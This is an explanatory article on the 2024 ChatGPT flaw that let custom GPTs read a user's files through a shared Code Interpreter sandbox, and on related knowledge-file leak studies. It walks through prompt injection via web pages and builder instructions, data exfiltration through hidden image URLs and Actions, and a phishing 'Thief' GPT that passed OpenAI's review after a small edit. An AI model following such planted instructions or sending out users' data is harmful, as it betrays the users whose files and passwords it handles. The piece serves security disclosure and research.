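# The 2024 ChatGPT flaw that let custom GPTs read a user's files through a shared Code Interpreter sandbox

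## ChatGPT's Code Interpreter and the arrival of custom GPTs

Until May 2024, ChatGPT gave each user one sandbox, an isolated Linux environment for running code and storing files, and all the custom GPTs the user opened shared it. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that other people and companies can configure and publish, so a stranger's GPT could read or overwrite files the user had uploaded elsewhere in ChatGPT. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found the flaw and disclosed it in early 2024 in *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. He later added that OpenAI had addressed it that May. Nothing he found let a GPT reach another user's sandbox.

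### From upload to answer

A language model by itself produces only text. Code Interpreter, the ChatGPT feature that uses the sandbox, lets the model write a Python program and then runs it, usually on a file the user has supplied. People use it to chart a spreadsheet, convert a file to another format or work through a calculation. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI first opened it to testers from a waitlist on 23 March 2023 and began releasing it to all subscribers of the paid ChatGPT Plus plan on 6 July. By the end of August OpenAI had renamed it Advanced Data Analysis, though the old name remained in the settings for custom GPTs.

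When a user attaches a file or asks for something that needs code, ChatGPT launches a container, a sandbox that runs a Linux system with its own files and processes, closed off from the others on the same hardware. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, Park's study for the security company Trend Micro, traces what happens next. A small web server inside the container saves the uploaded file in the folder /mnt/data, and the model writes Python that opens it from there. ChatGPT's own servers pass the code into the container, where it is run by a Jupyter kernel, a process that runs Python a piece at a time and keeps the variables in between. The output goes back to the model. Any chart or table that the program saves also goes into /mnt/data, and the user downloads it from there.

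If the program fails, the model can rewrite it and try again. Simon Willison, a software developer, had been using Code Interpreter almost daily for a couple of months when he described this in Latent Space's July 2023 podcast and essay, *Code Interpreter == GPT 4.5*. He had seen the model take four or five attempts to reach the right solution.

ChatGPT discards the sandbox and all its files after some idle time, and starts a new one at the next request. Rehberger could not establish how long the idle time was. Because the chat transcript survives the reset, the model can keep writing code for files that no longer exist. One of the podcast's hosts found that it got stuck in a loop doing this.

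### One sandbox per user

OpenAI designed the sandbox to confine the code that the model wrote. Its March 2023 announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, named "unintended side-effects in the real world" as the main concern. To reduce this risk, OpenAI blocked internet access from the sandbox and limited the resources each session could use. The announcement also said that a session would stay "alive for the duration of a chat conversation" and would come with some "ephemeral disk space". A reader would therefore have expected a new chat to start with an empty disk.

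In May 2023, before the general release, nikola, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, spent about 20 hours probing Code Interpreter and described the results in *Jailbreaking GPT-4′s code interpreter*. GPT-4, the model behind the tool at the time, would list rules for its sandbox when asked, and the post describes six that were easy to break. One was that every session is isolated. The author had the model save a small text file in one conversation and found it still there in another. According to the post, ChatGPT could assign a user to the same machine twice without resetting it in between. The author had never noticed two different users on one machine.

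Parts of the post are weak evidence. The author said they had no expertise in security, and conceded in the comments that GPT-4 had probably made up at least a third of the constraints it listed. The surviving file is stronger evidence, because one program wrote it and another read it back without relying on the model's description of itself.

Paul McMillan replied under the post that he had helped work on the feature, and OpenAI's announcement lists him among its contributors. He explained that OpenAI did not provision "more than a single sandbox per user", so files on disk could overlap when a user had several sessions open at once, while the rest of the execution state stayed separate. He agreed that this was "a bit surprising (though it has no security impact)" and said OpenAI had been discussing ways to make it more intuitive.

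His account, which reconciles the test with the announcement, is that each conversation had its own Python session and variables, but all of a user's sessions wrote to one disk. A single container can hold several sessions. *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system* (June 2024), a programmer's tour of the sandbox, records three Python kernels running at once in one container, though the programmer could only guess why.

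McMillan also wrote that OpenAI did not consider the model's rules about where it could read and write to be a security boundary. Some of those rules guided the model away from damaging the machine, and other limits kept users from jamming their own machines. The block on internet access, however, was meant to stop users from harming other people. He said the sandbox contained nothing private, and compared it to a virtual machine rented from Amazon, which nobody would be surprised to be able to look around. The same point appeared in a README file in the sandbox, which read, "we allocate a sandboxed Unix OS just for you".

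OpenAI applied this view in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. Willison's *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* quotes the terms, which exclude code execution inside the sandbox because it is an intended feature. Anyone who thinks they have broken out of the sandbox is asked to include the output of a command that identifies the machine.

This was a reasonable position in mid-2023. Isolation protects one party from another, and a sandbox then normally involved only the user, who uploaded the files, asked for the code and received the results. If a file turned up in the wrong chat, it was still with its owner. The likely harm was confusion, or at worst a program overwriting an older file of the same name. One commenter on the post made a similar argument, noting that other users could not access the machine and that it was short-lived. McMillan gave no reason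 for choosing one sandbox per user over one per conversation, and called the overlap "a bit of an implementation detail".

There were already some reasons for doubt. A user may upload a document that came from someone else, and it can contain a prompt injection, which is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. A stranger could in principle have influenced the code in a sandbox that way, although the code would have had no internet connection to send anything out. Another commenter objected more generally that even if the leftover files only ever reached the same user, keeping them "violates an assumption that things outside of the VM might be relying on". Within months OpenAI had built custom GPTs, to which this objection applied.

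### Custom GPTs and the GPT Store

OpenAI announced custom GPTs on 6 November 2023. *Introducing GPTs* (OpenAI, 2023) described them as tailored versions of ChatGPT that anyone could make without programming, for private use, for a company or for the public. The person or company that makes a custom GPT is called its builder.

Willison (2023), in *Exploring GPTs*, described the parts of a custom GPT a week later. The builder writes instructions in ordinary language for how the model should behave in every chat with that GPT. The builder can also attach knowledge files, which are documents for the GPT to use in its answers, and turn the built-in web browsing, image generation and Code Interpreter tools on or off. The builder can connect the GPT to outside services by defining Actions, which require a description of each service's interface. The model determines during the conversation when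 to call a service.

Builders could share their GPTs from the start, and the GPT Store, OpenAI's public catalogue, opened on 10 January 2024. By then users had created over 3 million GPTs, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*. To list one there, a builder had to verify a name or a website. OpenAI checked GPTs against its usage policies through a mixture of human and automated review, and users could report any that they thought harmful. Both using and making GPTs required a paid plan in this period. (OpenAI is now replacing custom GPTs with plugins; OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for affected Enterprise workspaces.)

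Outside companies had been present in ChatGPT since March 2023 through plugins, the forerunner of Actions. But those plugins called the companies' own servers, and users had to choose either plugins or Code Interpreter from a menu. One of the feature requests on the Latent Space podcast that July was to use the two together. A custom GPT could have both Actions and Code Interpreter, along with instructions that the user had not written.

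Willison, for example, wanted one of his own GPTs to run JavaScript as well as Python in Code Interpreter, so he attached a copy of Deno, a program that executes JavaScript. He instructed the model to always start by making the Deno file in /mnt/data executable and then running it as a check. Anyone who asked this GPT a question would therefore have a program Willison chose running in their own sandbox, under instructions that ChatGPT did not show them. The GPT was harmless, and he published its instructions in full. But a malicious builder could have used the same method without breaking in, because the feature was designed to run code.

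Files from different owners also began to mix. Willison reported that knowledge files were stored in the same space as Code Interpreter's files, so a user could ask a GPT with both features for a download link to the builder's documents. McMillan's remark that the sandbox held nothing private had been about OpenAI's own material. The sandbox could now hold one builder's documents alongside a user's bank statements, while a second builder's instructions determined what code ran. OpenAI still kept one sandbox per user, and the old "implementation detail" became the flaw that Rehberger reported.

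In November 2023, Willison objected that a stranger could change ChatGPT's behaviour without his knowledge, and asked OpenAI to let users view a GPT's instructions. He also did not want to upload files to a GPT unless he knew "exactly what it's going to do with them". That caution makes sense for files a user deliberately gives to a GPT, but it would not have protected someone who had given a file only to ordinary ChatGPT and then opened a third-party GPT while the sandbox was still running.

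OpenAI's public assurances did not cover this case either. "Your chats with GPTs are not shared with builders," the company wrote on launch day, adding that users would choose whether data could be sent to any third-party service a GPT used. BigDATAwire (2023), a trade publication, repeated the assurance the next day. Taken literally, the first statement meant that OpenAI did not give builders transcripts of conversations. But a builder's instructions operated inside the conversation, with access to whatever the sandbox contained. Users had little reason to think about the difference, because the announcement did not mention that GPTs shared storage with one another and with ChatGPT itself.

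## How one GPT could read another's files and send them out

In his post on Embrace The Red, Rehberger described how he tested for the shared sandbox using only the ChatGPT chat window. He uploaded a test file to an ordinary chat and asked for a list of what was in /mnt/data, which included the file. When he started a new chat with a public custom GPT that had Code Interpreter enabled and asked the same question, it listed the same file.

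The hostname, the name assigned to a Linux machine, was also the same in both chats. This match helps show that the file listing was real, since language models can invent a plausible one. The custom GPT had not seen the earlier chat, so it was unlikely to have guessed both the file's name and the hostname. ChatGPT also displayed an "Analyzing…" label when it ran code, so a tester could confirm that the listing came from code that had run.

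The test worked only if both chats belonged to the same user, the custom GPT had Code Interpreter turned on, and the sandbox was still running. An attacker who built the GPT could turn Code Interpreter on. Users had no button to discard the sandbox early. For a while Rehberger had used a Python command that seemed to reset it, but the command had stopped working. He advised users to have Code Interpreter delete their files after finishing a task, and to check the folder for leftovers.

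### A bank spreadsheet in the wrong chat

Rehberger illustrated the risk with a personal finance file. Suppose a user uploads a year of bank transactions to ordinary ChatGPT as a CSV file (a table stored as plain text) and asks how much went on rent and food. ChatGPT saves the file in /mnt/data, and the model writes a program that opens it and adds up the spending in each category.

A few minutes later the same user opens a stranger's GPT to plan a holiday. The builder has instructed the model to start by running some Python, much as Willison's JavaScript GPT did. The code searches /mnt/data, finds the CSV and prints its contents. The output goes back to the model, so the user's bank transactions are now in that conversation, although the user never gave this GPT a file.

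Rehberger demonstrated the access but not the malicious instructions, because he typed the request to list the files himself. In an attack, the builder would have to put the request in the GPT's instructions, and the model would have to carry it out without the user asking. Willison's GPT makes this plausible. An attentive user might have noticed the "Analyzing…" label and wondered why a holiday planner was running code, but the label would have looked normal in a GPT for charts or spreadsheets.

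### Altered files and exposed knowledge

Rehberger reported that the custom GPT could also overwrite the files it found, although his detailed steps go only as far as listing the folder. In the finance example, the holiday GPT could change some of the amounts in the CSV. If the user then returned to the first chat and asked for the yearly total, ChatGPT would open the altered file and give a wrong answer. The copy on the user's computer would still be correct, but the user would have little reason to compare the two.

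Overwriting files is in one respect easier than stealing them, because nothing has to leave the sandbox, so OpenAI's block on internet access did not prevent it. Rehberger warned builders that another GPT could write files that influenced their GPTs. A planted document might, for instance, contain a prompt injection, although he did not describe testing that.

The shared folder also exposed builders' own documents. According to Embrace The Red, when a GPT with knowledge files first ran Code Interpreter in a chat, ChatGPT copied those files into the shared folder, where every other GPT the user opened could read them. Builders could avoid this by leaving Code Interpreter off, which Rehberger recommended for any private GPT with knowledge files.

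By November 2023, OpenAI was warning GPT builders, when they uploaded a knowledge file, that users could download it if Code Interpreter was on, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's custom ChatGPTs might let users download your uploaded knowledge files* (2023). That warning was only about people who chatted with the GPT. Someone who built a private GPT for their own use, perhaps with tax records or a draft contract attached, had no other users to worry about, but the shared sandbox still gave a stranger's GPT access to those documents.

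In May 2024, Su, Zhao and colleagues reported the same behaviour in *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, which does not cite Rehberger's post. They opened several GPTs that had knowledge files, one after another, and listed /mnt/data in each. In the last one, they could see the files of all the GPTs they had opened. They also found that different users had separate containers, which agrees with Rehberger's report that files were shared only within one user's account.

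Su and colleagues considered a dishonest user who wants builders' documents, whereas Rehberger was mainly worried about a dishonest builder taking files from an innocent user. Some builders tried to protect their files by instructing the GPT never to reveal them or offer download links. The attacker could get around this by making a GPT with no such instructions and opening it last, after the GPTs that held the documents. Even carefully written instructions therefore couldn't protect a builder's files from a less protected GPT in the same sandbox. Because the attacker was the user, they could download any files the GPT found.

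To steal a file, a dishonest builder would need the GPT to send the file's contents from the user's conversation to a server the builder controlled. In the finance example, the bank transactions have reached the model, but the builder cannot see them because they are still inside the user's conversation. The sandbox cannot send them out either, because it cannot connect to the internet.

### Hidden images

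One way to send a file's contents out was through the images that ChatGPT displayed in its replies. A model can include an image by writing its web address, and the user's browser fetches the image from that address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that such a request also gives the website the address itself, which websites commonly record. If the model adds private text to the end of the address, the site's owner receives that text. The image can be a single invisible pixel, so the user may see nothing unusual.

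The model could receive a file's contents from the sandbox as program output and include them in an image address, which the user's browser would then request. The sandbox's block on internet access did not prevent this, because the request came from the browser.

Rehberger and another researcher, Roman Samoilenko, had independently discovered the image technique in the spring of 2023, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI said at the time that this was a feature it did not plan to address. After the launch of custom GPTs, Rehberger built one that used the technique. Embrace The Red's *Malicious ChatGPT Agents*, published on 12 December 2023, describes this "Thief" GPT, which offered to play tic-tac-toe. Before the game, it asked for an email address and a password, supposedly for personalisation and security. It used a hidden image to send whatever the user typed to Rehberger's server.

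Rehberger also tested whether OpenAI would let him publish the Thief GPT. New GPTs were private by default, and when he tried to share this one more widely, OpenAI's automatic check rejected it for breaking the company's guidelines. He made a small change to the GPT's definition and it passed. ChatGPT then told him the GPT might appear in the GPT Store, which had not yet opened, so he restricted it to people with the link. He suspected that a language model was doing the checking, in which case a dubious GPT could sometimes pass by luck. He had reported the Thief GPT to OpenAI on 13 November, and the company closed the report two days later as "Not Applicable".

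The Thief GPT showed that a published custom GPT could send a user's data to an outside server without asking. But it took only what people typed into the chat and did not use the sandbox.

OpenAI began to restrict the image route about a week after that post appeared. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* reports that the ChatGPT website now checked an image's address with an OpenAI server before displaying the image, and did not fetch it if the check found the address unsafe. This stopped Rehberger's demonstration, which had still worked the day before.

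The fix was only partial, because ChatGPT still displayed some images from arbitrary websites. Rehberger could not work out how it chose them. In a quick test, he assigned a separate image address to each of 36 letters and digits, and ChatGPT displayed nine of the images. He used this to send out the word "hi". The method was slow and easier to spot, and a spreadsheet of several thousand characters would have needed thousands of image requests. Willison (2023) welcomed the change in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* but found it "a bit weird" that OpenAI had not simply blocked images from outside sites. Microsoft had done roughly that for Bing Chat in May 2023, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*.

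The iPhone app did not have the check. Each version of ChatGPT had to request the check from OpenAI's server, and in December 2023 only the website did. Rehberger (2024) wrote in *Trust No AI* that mobile clients had remained vulnerable and that the macOS app OpenAI released in 2024 also lacked the check.

When Rehberger disclosed the shared sandbox in early 2024, a malicious GPT would have had trouble sending out a whole bank spreadsheet through images on the website. It could still have leaked a small amount, such as a few characters of an account number. There is no sign that OpenAI had closed the original route on the iPhone by then. Rehberger later found other ways around the website's check, and OpenAI strengthened it around August 2025.

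### Actions

Actions were a more direct way to get data out, because part of their purpose was to send it to outside services. A builder could connect a GPT to their own server, and ChatGPT would write requests to it using information from the conversation, with the user's approval as the safeguard.

In *OpenAI Custom GPTs* (February 2024), Palo Alto Networks researchers describe building a GPT with an Action that took the user's location and bank. Before the GPT used an Action, ChatGPT opened a window asking the user to confirm. Once the user agreed, the outside service received the data. The researchers noted that ChatGPT had no mechanism to hold back personal information, so protecting that information depended entirely on the user understanding what was about to be sent.

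Builders could influence how often ChatGPT asked that question. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* says that a builder can mark an operation, such as booking and paying for a hotel room, as "consequential", and ChatGPT must then ask every time. If the builder marks it as not consequential, the window includes an "always allow" button. If the builder does not specify, ChatGPT offers the button for requests that fetch information and asks every time for all others.

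This arrangement works well when the builder is honest and the user might make a mistake. It is weaker against a malicious builder, who chooses the label. In the finance example, the holiday planner could have an Action for looking up hotel prices. A user who clicked "always allow" on the first harmless search might not see what later requests contained. According to the notes, each request is limited to just under 100,000 characters, enough for a table of 1,000 transactions at 60 characters each. But no source describes anyone testing this with a file from the shared sandbox, and a user who read the approval window carefully could have refused.

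From 8 April 2024, according to OpenAI's *GPT Release Notes*, Actions could include files that Code Interpreter had created. This made files easier to send, because a GPT would previously have had to print a file's contents into the conversation and copy the text into a request. Rehberger had reported the shared sandbox five months earlier, but OpenAI did not fix it until May, so the flaw and the new feature overlapped for a few weeks. The release note mentions only files that Code Interpreter created, and the bank CSV was an upload. A program could have saved a copy of the CSV under a new name, but it is unclear whether ChatGPT would have let an Action send that copy.

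### From separate demonstrations to a full attack

Rehberger showed that one GPT could reach another's files, as did Su and colleagues. The Thief GPT showed that a custom GPT could send data out. Neither Rehberger nor Su and colleagues demonstrated the complete theft, where a stranger's GPT takes a file the user uploaded elsewhere and sends it to the GPT's builder.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT's Python code writer has a major security hole* describes a test that Avram Piltch, a journalist at Tom's Hardware, ran in November 2023 to follow up a technique Rehberger had reported. Piltch uploaded a text file containing a fake password and a fake API key, which is a code that gives a program access to a service. He then gave ChatGPT the address of a weather page in which he had hidden instructions. ChatGPT followed them, collected the file's contents and sent them to his server as part of a web address.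 The attack stole the contents of a file from the sandbox, but it used a web page rather than a custom GPT, and the victim had to paste the page's address into the chat.

These results make it very likely that the full attack was possible on the ChatGPT website between the launch of custom GPTs and the introduction of the image check in the second half of December 2023. During those weeks, GPTs shared the sandbox, ChatGPT could be made to send out a file's contents, and a GPT could send data through hidden images without approval. It is still uncertain whether the model would have followed a builder's instructions through every step. After the image check, the attack is less likely to have been possible on the website, where an attacker would have needed either a way past the check or a user who approved an Action. It is more likely to have remained possible in the iPhone app.

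Researchers later showed a custom GPT taking data from a file without the user's approval. In Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), a GPT posing as a personal doctor sent out a patient's name from an uploaded PDF, along with its own medical assessment. However, the user had given the file to that same GPT, and the leak relied on a different flaw, which OpenAI had fixed by 20 February 2026.

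None of these accounts reports that anyone used the shared sandbox against real users, but that is only weak evidence that nobody did. Victims would have had to notice code running in a GPT that did not need it, or connect a later misuse of their data with a chat they had probably forgotten. Su and colleagues tested 1,000 GPTs for several other security problems but did not look for any that searched the folder for other people's files.

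## The report to OpenAI and the company's response

Rehberger reported the shared sandbox to OpenAI in early November 2023, within days of the launch of custom GPTs. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI confirmed that it was a security problem but did not answer his later questions about its status. This differed from McMillan's earlier view that the arrangement had no security impact. Rehberger published the flaw more than 90 days after reporting it, and it still worked on the day he wrote. OpenAI addressed it in May 2024.

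The text of the post gives no publication date, but two details narrow it down. Custom GPTs launched on 6 November 2023, so 90 days from a report about them could not have ended before 4 February 2024. The post also calls Google's chatbot "Bard (now Gemini)", a name Google adopted on 8 February. He added the note about the fix later, so the post itself appeared between 8 February and May.

### Publishing before the fix

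Security researchers usually report a flaw to the company privately and give it time to fix the problem before they tell the public. Many set a 90-day deadline and then publish whether or not a fix is ready, so that the company cannot delay indefinitely. Rehberger cited this industry norm as his reason for publishing.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023) reports that OpenAI required researchers to keep a vulnerability confidential until its security team authorised disclosure. The team aimed to authorise disclosure within 90 days of a report, but the article mentions no right to publish if it missed that target. Rehberger's post does not mention any authorisation or say whether he reported the flaw through the bounty programme.

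OpenAI has since given reasons both for waiting and for publishing. In its policy on cataloguing vulnerabilities, OpenAI (2025) asks people who report flaws in its products to keep quiet while it works on a fix, because secrecy can protect users. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other companies' software. In that policy, OpenAI does not commit to a strict timeline and reserves the right to publish if the other company does not respond or has not acted "with appropriate diligence". Neither policy existed in early 2024, but by the standard OpenAI now applies to others, three months without a fix or a status update would have been a good argument for publishing.

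Secrecy also offered limited protection because the flaw was easy to find. Rehberger's test needed only two chats and a request to list a folder, and McMillan had already described the single sandbox on a public forum. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported a related problem in *A New Era in LLM Security*. They uploaded a file called secret.txt to one chat, deleted the chat and then listed /mnt/data from a new one. The file was still there, even when they opened the new chat on another device.

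They did this within one user's account and did not test custom GPTs. They worried that someone might delete a chat, assume its files had been deleted too, and later ask ChatGPT to merge everything in the folder into a document to share. Rehberger had reported the sharing behind the vulnerability about three months before their paper appeared, but they wrote that OpenAI was unaware of the vulnerability.

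The strongest reason to delay the post was that it showed dishonest builders how to exploit the flaw. The GPT Store had opened only weeks earlier, and the flaw remained open for up to three more months. During that time it also became easier to get data past OpenAI's check on image addresses. Wu and colleagues found that the check accepted any address that had already appeared in the conversation. They had ChatGPT save a user's chat history to an online document and put the document's link into an image address. ChatGPT then wrote that address in the conversation before displaying the image. The length of the history did not matter, because the image request carried only the link. The attack worked with all eight web-browsing plugins they tried, but they started it from a malicious web page and did not try it from a custom GPT.

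On balance, publishing the flaw was reasonable. OpenAI had had time to act, and readers of the post could protect themselves immediately by deleting their files or avoiding strangers' GPTs. But most ChatGPT users probably never saw the post, and there is no evidence on whether it made OpenAI act sooner.

### Recommendations and an interim change

Rehberger had sent OpenAI two recommendations with his November report. The first was to give every GPT session its own container, so that OpenAI's own GPTs, private GPTs and public GPTs would no longer share computing or storage. This would have kept a user's files in one session out of reach of GPTs in other sessions, however malicious their instructions were. In the finance example, the holiday planner would have searched a folder that did not contain the bank CSV. But a user with five chats running code would have needed five containers instead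 of one.

He also recommended static analysis, which examines a GPT's definition without running it, to catch hidden or malicious instructions. This is less reliable than separate containers, because a builder can describe the same action in many ways. The Thief GPT had passed OpenAI's existing check after a small edit. But better checks could catch some GPTs that separate containers would not stop, such as one that asks users for their passwords.

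He advised users not to upload or create sensitive files in Code Interpreter, and to be careful with third-party GPTs and other people's prompts. For work that did not need code, he suggested ChatGPT Classic, a GPT from OpenAI without Code Interpreter. The advice was sound but hard to follow, because avoiding sensitive files ruled out some of the tool's most useful jobs, such as adding up a year of bank transactions. Deleting the files afterwards worked only if the user remembered to before opening a third-party GPT.

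Before he published, Rehberger noticed that OpenAI now left Code Interpreter off by default in new GPTs. He recommended that setting for private GPTs with knowledge files. The default protected builders who attached documents and left it unchanged.

The new default did little to protect users, because a dishonest builder could turn Code Interpreter back on, and the GPT could then read whatever the user had left in the sandbox. Rehberger mentioned the change only for new GPTs, and millions already existed. He said only that this "seems to be" a change OpenAI had made in response. OpenAI might have had another reason, since it already knew that users could download a GPT's knowledge files when Code Interpreter was on.

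### How OpenAI classed related reports

Rehberger also reported the Thief GPT that month, but OpenAI closed that ticket as "Not Applicable" within two days. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI did not answer two follow-up questions.

OpenAI did not publicly explain the difference, but its bounty rules may explain it. TechTarget quotes a rule that excluded problems with the content of prompts and responses unless they had an "additional directly verifiable security impact" on a service the programme covered. OpenAI may have seen the Thief GPT as a content problem, since it was a chatbot following dishonest instructions. That reading would be questionable, because the user's password arrived at an outside server. However, OpenAI had already declined to address the hidden-image technique that sent it there, so closing the ticket was at least consistent with that decision.

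The rule that put code execution inside the sandbox out of scope could appear to exclude the shared-sandbox flaw too. Willison quoted the rule in November 2024, so its wording may have been different a year earlier. The rule makes sense when people run code on their own files, because doing so gives them no access they did not already have.

The flaw Rehberger reported let a GPT read files that the user had never given it, including another builder's documents, without breaking out of the sandbox. The command that OpenAI asks researchers to run as evidence of a breakout would therefore have shown an ordinary sandbox. The flaw also differed from the model safety issues that the programme excluded, which according to SiliconANGLE were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI could fix this one by changing how it assigned containers, without changing the model.

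xAI has also dismissed reports about what its chatbot can be made to do. In December 2024, Willison noted that the company had closed all of Rehberger's reports about Grok as "Informational". OpenAI has since broadened what it accepts. SecurityBrief UK's *OpenAI launches safety bug bounty for AI abuse risks* (2026) describes a second programme, launched in March 2026, for risks that may not count as traditional security vulnerabilities. OpenAI may also reward flaws outside the programme's listed categories, case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and have specific remedies. A report like the one on the Thief GPT would have a better chance under this programme.

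### Bard and OpenAI's developer service

Rehberger also compared ChatGPT with Bard, which seemed not to share anything in its container between chats. He did not describe how he tested this, so the remark is only weak evidence that Google had solved the problem.

More documentation exists for OpenAI's Assistants API, which let developers build assistants into their own software. In *Assistants Code Intepreter API*, a forum thread from around the time custom GPTs launched, Landon quotes OpenAI's price of $0.03 per Code Interpreter session. If an assistant used the tool in two threads at once, OpenAI created two sessions and charged for both. Each session stayed active for an hour by default. OpenAI's *Assistants API (v2) FAQ* defines a thread as a conversation session between an assistant and a user.

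OpenAI was already separating Code Interpreter sessions by conversation in its developer service while ChatGPT kept one sandbox per user. The pricing text that describes this doesn't cover file storage, so the developer sessions could still have shared a disk, as ChatGPT's did.

Developers had a more obvious need for isolation, because a single developer might serve thousands of people and one sandbox per developer would have mixed strangers' files. OpenAI's documentation gives "one thread per end-user" as an example. In ChatGPT, one sandbox per user kept strangers' files apart, but GPTs from different builders still shared that user's sandbox.

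### What is known of the fix

The only known source for the fix is a one-sentence update to Rehberger's post, which says OpenAI addressed the vulnerability in May 2024. It does not give the day, explain what OpenAI changed or say whether Rehberger tested the result. OpenAI might have given each GPT or each chat its own sandbox. Either change would have stopped one GPT from reading another's files. But with one sandbox per GPT, a file from a deleted chat could still have appeared in a new chat with the same GPT, much as Wu and colleagues had found in ordinary ChatGPT.

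OpenAI's release notes for GPTs do not mention the fix. Their only entry for that month is that Actions could now return up to 10 files per request, though OpenAI notes on the page that it may not list every change. OpenAI's *Improvements to data analysis in ChatGPT* (2024), published on 16 May, does not mention the fix either. It announced imports from Google Drive and Microsoft OneDrive, along with interactive tables and charts, and its paragraph on security covers model training, encryption and compliance. Easier imports would probably have brought more private documents into the sandbox, which was a good reason to separate GPTs by then, but nothing published connects the two changes.

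The flaw would probably not have received a CVE number, the standard identifier in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Under its 2025 policy, OpenAI generally assigns these numbers to flaws in software it distributes, not to flaws on its own servers. The lack of a CVE number is therefore weak evidence of how serious OpenAI considered the flaw.

Rehberger's post and the press coverage searched contain no mention of a bounty payment, though OpenAI could have paid him without either side announcing it. When it launched the bounty programme, OpenAI (2023) offered between $200 and $20,000, depending on severity. Searches found no OpenAI statement about the flaw, no notice to users and no action by a regulator. If OpenAI checked whether any GPT had used the shared sandbox to take files before May 2024, it does not appear to have published the result.

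## Data leaks and safeguards in the GPT Store after the fix

The flaw that OpenAI addressed in May 2024 exposed a user's files to other people's GPTs. A separate problem lets people who use a GPT access its builder's knowledge files. Giving each GPT or each chat its own sandbox could not solve this, because the same GPT holds the builder's files and handles the user's requests.

Both problems involve Code Interpreter because ChatGPT puts both kinds of file in /mnt/data, where any program in the sandbox can open them. Knowledge files can also leak by a route that does not use the sandbox, which complicates the measurements.

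### How often GPTs leak their knowledge files

Three research teams measured the problem, and their results appear to differ widely. Su and colleagues, who had also noticed the shared sandbox, published their results in the month of the fix. *Understanding and Detecting File Knowledge Leakage in GPT App Ecosystem* (Yan, Guan and colleagues, 2025) tested popular GPTs, while *When GPT Spills the Tea* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) drew a random sample of GPTs with knowledge files.

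| Study | GPTs tested | What counted as a leak | GPTs that leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | 1,000 with data-analysis, code or file-handling features | A successful request for knowledge files | 412 (41.2%) |
| Yan and colleagues | 1,331 popular GPTs with knowledge files | Complete files in network traffic | 618 (46.4%) |
| Shen and colleagues | 296 with knowledge files and Code Interpreter on | Download of an original file | 284 (95.95%) |
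| Shen and colleagues | 154 with knowledge files and Code Interpreter off | Download of an original file | 0 |

Su and colleagues reported leaks in 41.2% of all 1,000 GPTs in their sample, including any without files. Shen and colleagues found knowledge files in only 24% of the 651,022 GPTs whose public details they examined. At that rate, about 240 of the 1,000 would have had files, fewer than the 412 reported as leaking. Su and colleagues chose GPTs that handled files, so their sample may have had an unusually high share with files. The model may also have hallucinated some of the files it listed, a problem that Shen and colleagues point out in earlier studies.

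Yan and colleagues started with 8,000 GPTs, the 1,000 most popular in each of eight categories, and kept the 1,331 that a third-party catalogue listed as having knowledge files. They could not open 165 of these, and another 24 gave no valid response. That left 1,142 working GPTs, and 618 is 54% of that total.

Their figure also covers a different kind of leak, in which ChatGPT's servers sent the text of some knowledge files to the user's browser while a GPT prepared its answer. The chat did not display this text, but anyone who recorded the network traffic could read it. The team also asked the GPTs for their files directly, using commands such as one that lists /mnt/data, and 885 GPTs exposed file names or some of the contents.

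Shen and colleagues' test was the clearest, because the original file either downloaded or did not. Among GPTs with Code Interpreter on, the download failed for 12. Six of these had a fault that broke every download link, and the other six had instructions from the builder not to disclose files. Across all 450 GPTs, downloads worked for 63%. That is much closer to the rates in the other two studies, so much of the apparent disagreement comes from splitting the sample by whether Code Interpreter was on.

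The sample overrepresented GPTs with Code Interpreter, which was on in 66% of the sample but in only 54% of all the GPTs with knowledge files that the team had catalogued. This does not affect the rates within each group. Shen and colleagues applied the 95.95% figure to the whole catalogue and estimated that about 80,000 GPTs were at risk.

OpenAI had tried to prevent these downloads by having ChatGPT return an error when anyone but the GPT's builder clicked a link to a knowledge file. But the restriction applied only to the original file. If a user had the model copy the file inside the sandbox, ChatGPT treated the copy as new and let the user download it.

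Turning Code Interpreter off stopped the downloads, but files still leaked through network traffic. Shen and colleagues found that this leak exposed 55% of the knowledge files in the GPTs they tested. ChatGPT sent the smallest files first and stopped at roughly 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. This probably explains why Yan and colleagues found only five of one GPT's ten listed files in its traffic.

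Yan and colleagues found internal bank audit records among the leaked documents. Shen and colleagues examined 566 leaked PDFs and judged that 163 infringed copyright, including books from major publishers and exam training materials priced above $2,000. Leaks can also harm users, because Yan and colleagues warn that an attacker could use stolen files to build a convincing copy of a GPT and collect personal information from people who trust it.

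### OpenAI's warning to builders

Shen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, which acknowledged them. Their paper describes no fuller reply. Since November 2023, OpenAI had shown builders a notice that users could download knowledge files if Code Interpreter was on.

The notice was accurate, and builders who acted on it were safe from downloads, which succeeded in none of the 154 cases. It may have been enough for builders whose files were a recipe collection or a public manual. But it seems inconsistent with the restriction on download links, because OpenAI had little reason to block the direct link if it accepted that users could download knowledge files. A builder who tried that link from a second account would have seen an error and could easily have concluded that the files were protected.

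Many builders kept Code Interpreter on even after OpenAI turned it off by default in new GPTs. The 54% figure comes from data collected in July 2024, months after Rehberger noticed the change. Some of the GPTs with the tool on were older than the change, and others, such as those that analyse spreadsheets, needed it to do their job.

Builders in that position could only instruct the model to refuse, which was unreliable. Shen and colleagues took three such instructions from real GPTs and combined each with three ordinary sets of instructions. One protected the test files when it was the GPT's only instruction but failed in all three combinations. The best one, which explicitly prohibited downloading and copying, stopped every download in two combinations, but a quarter of the files leaked in the third.

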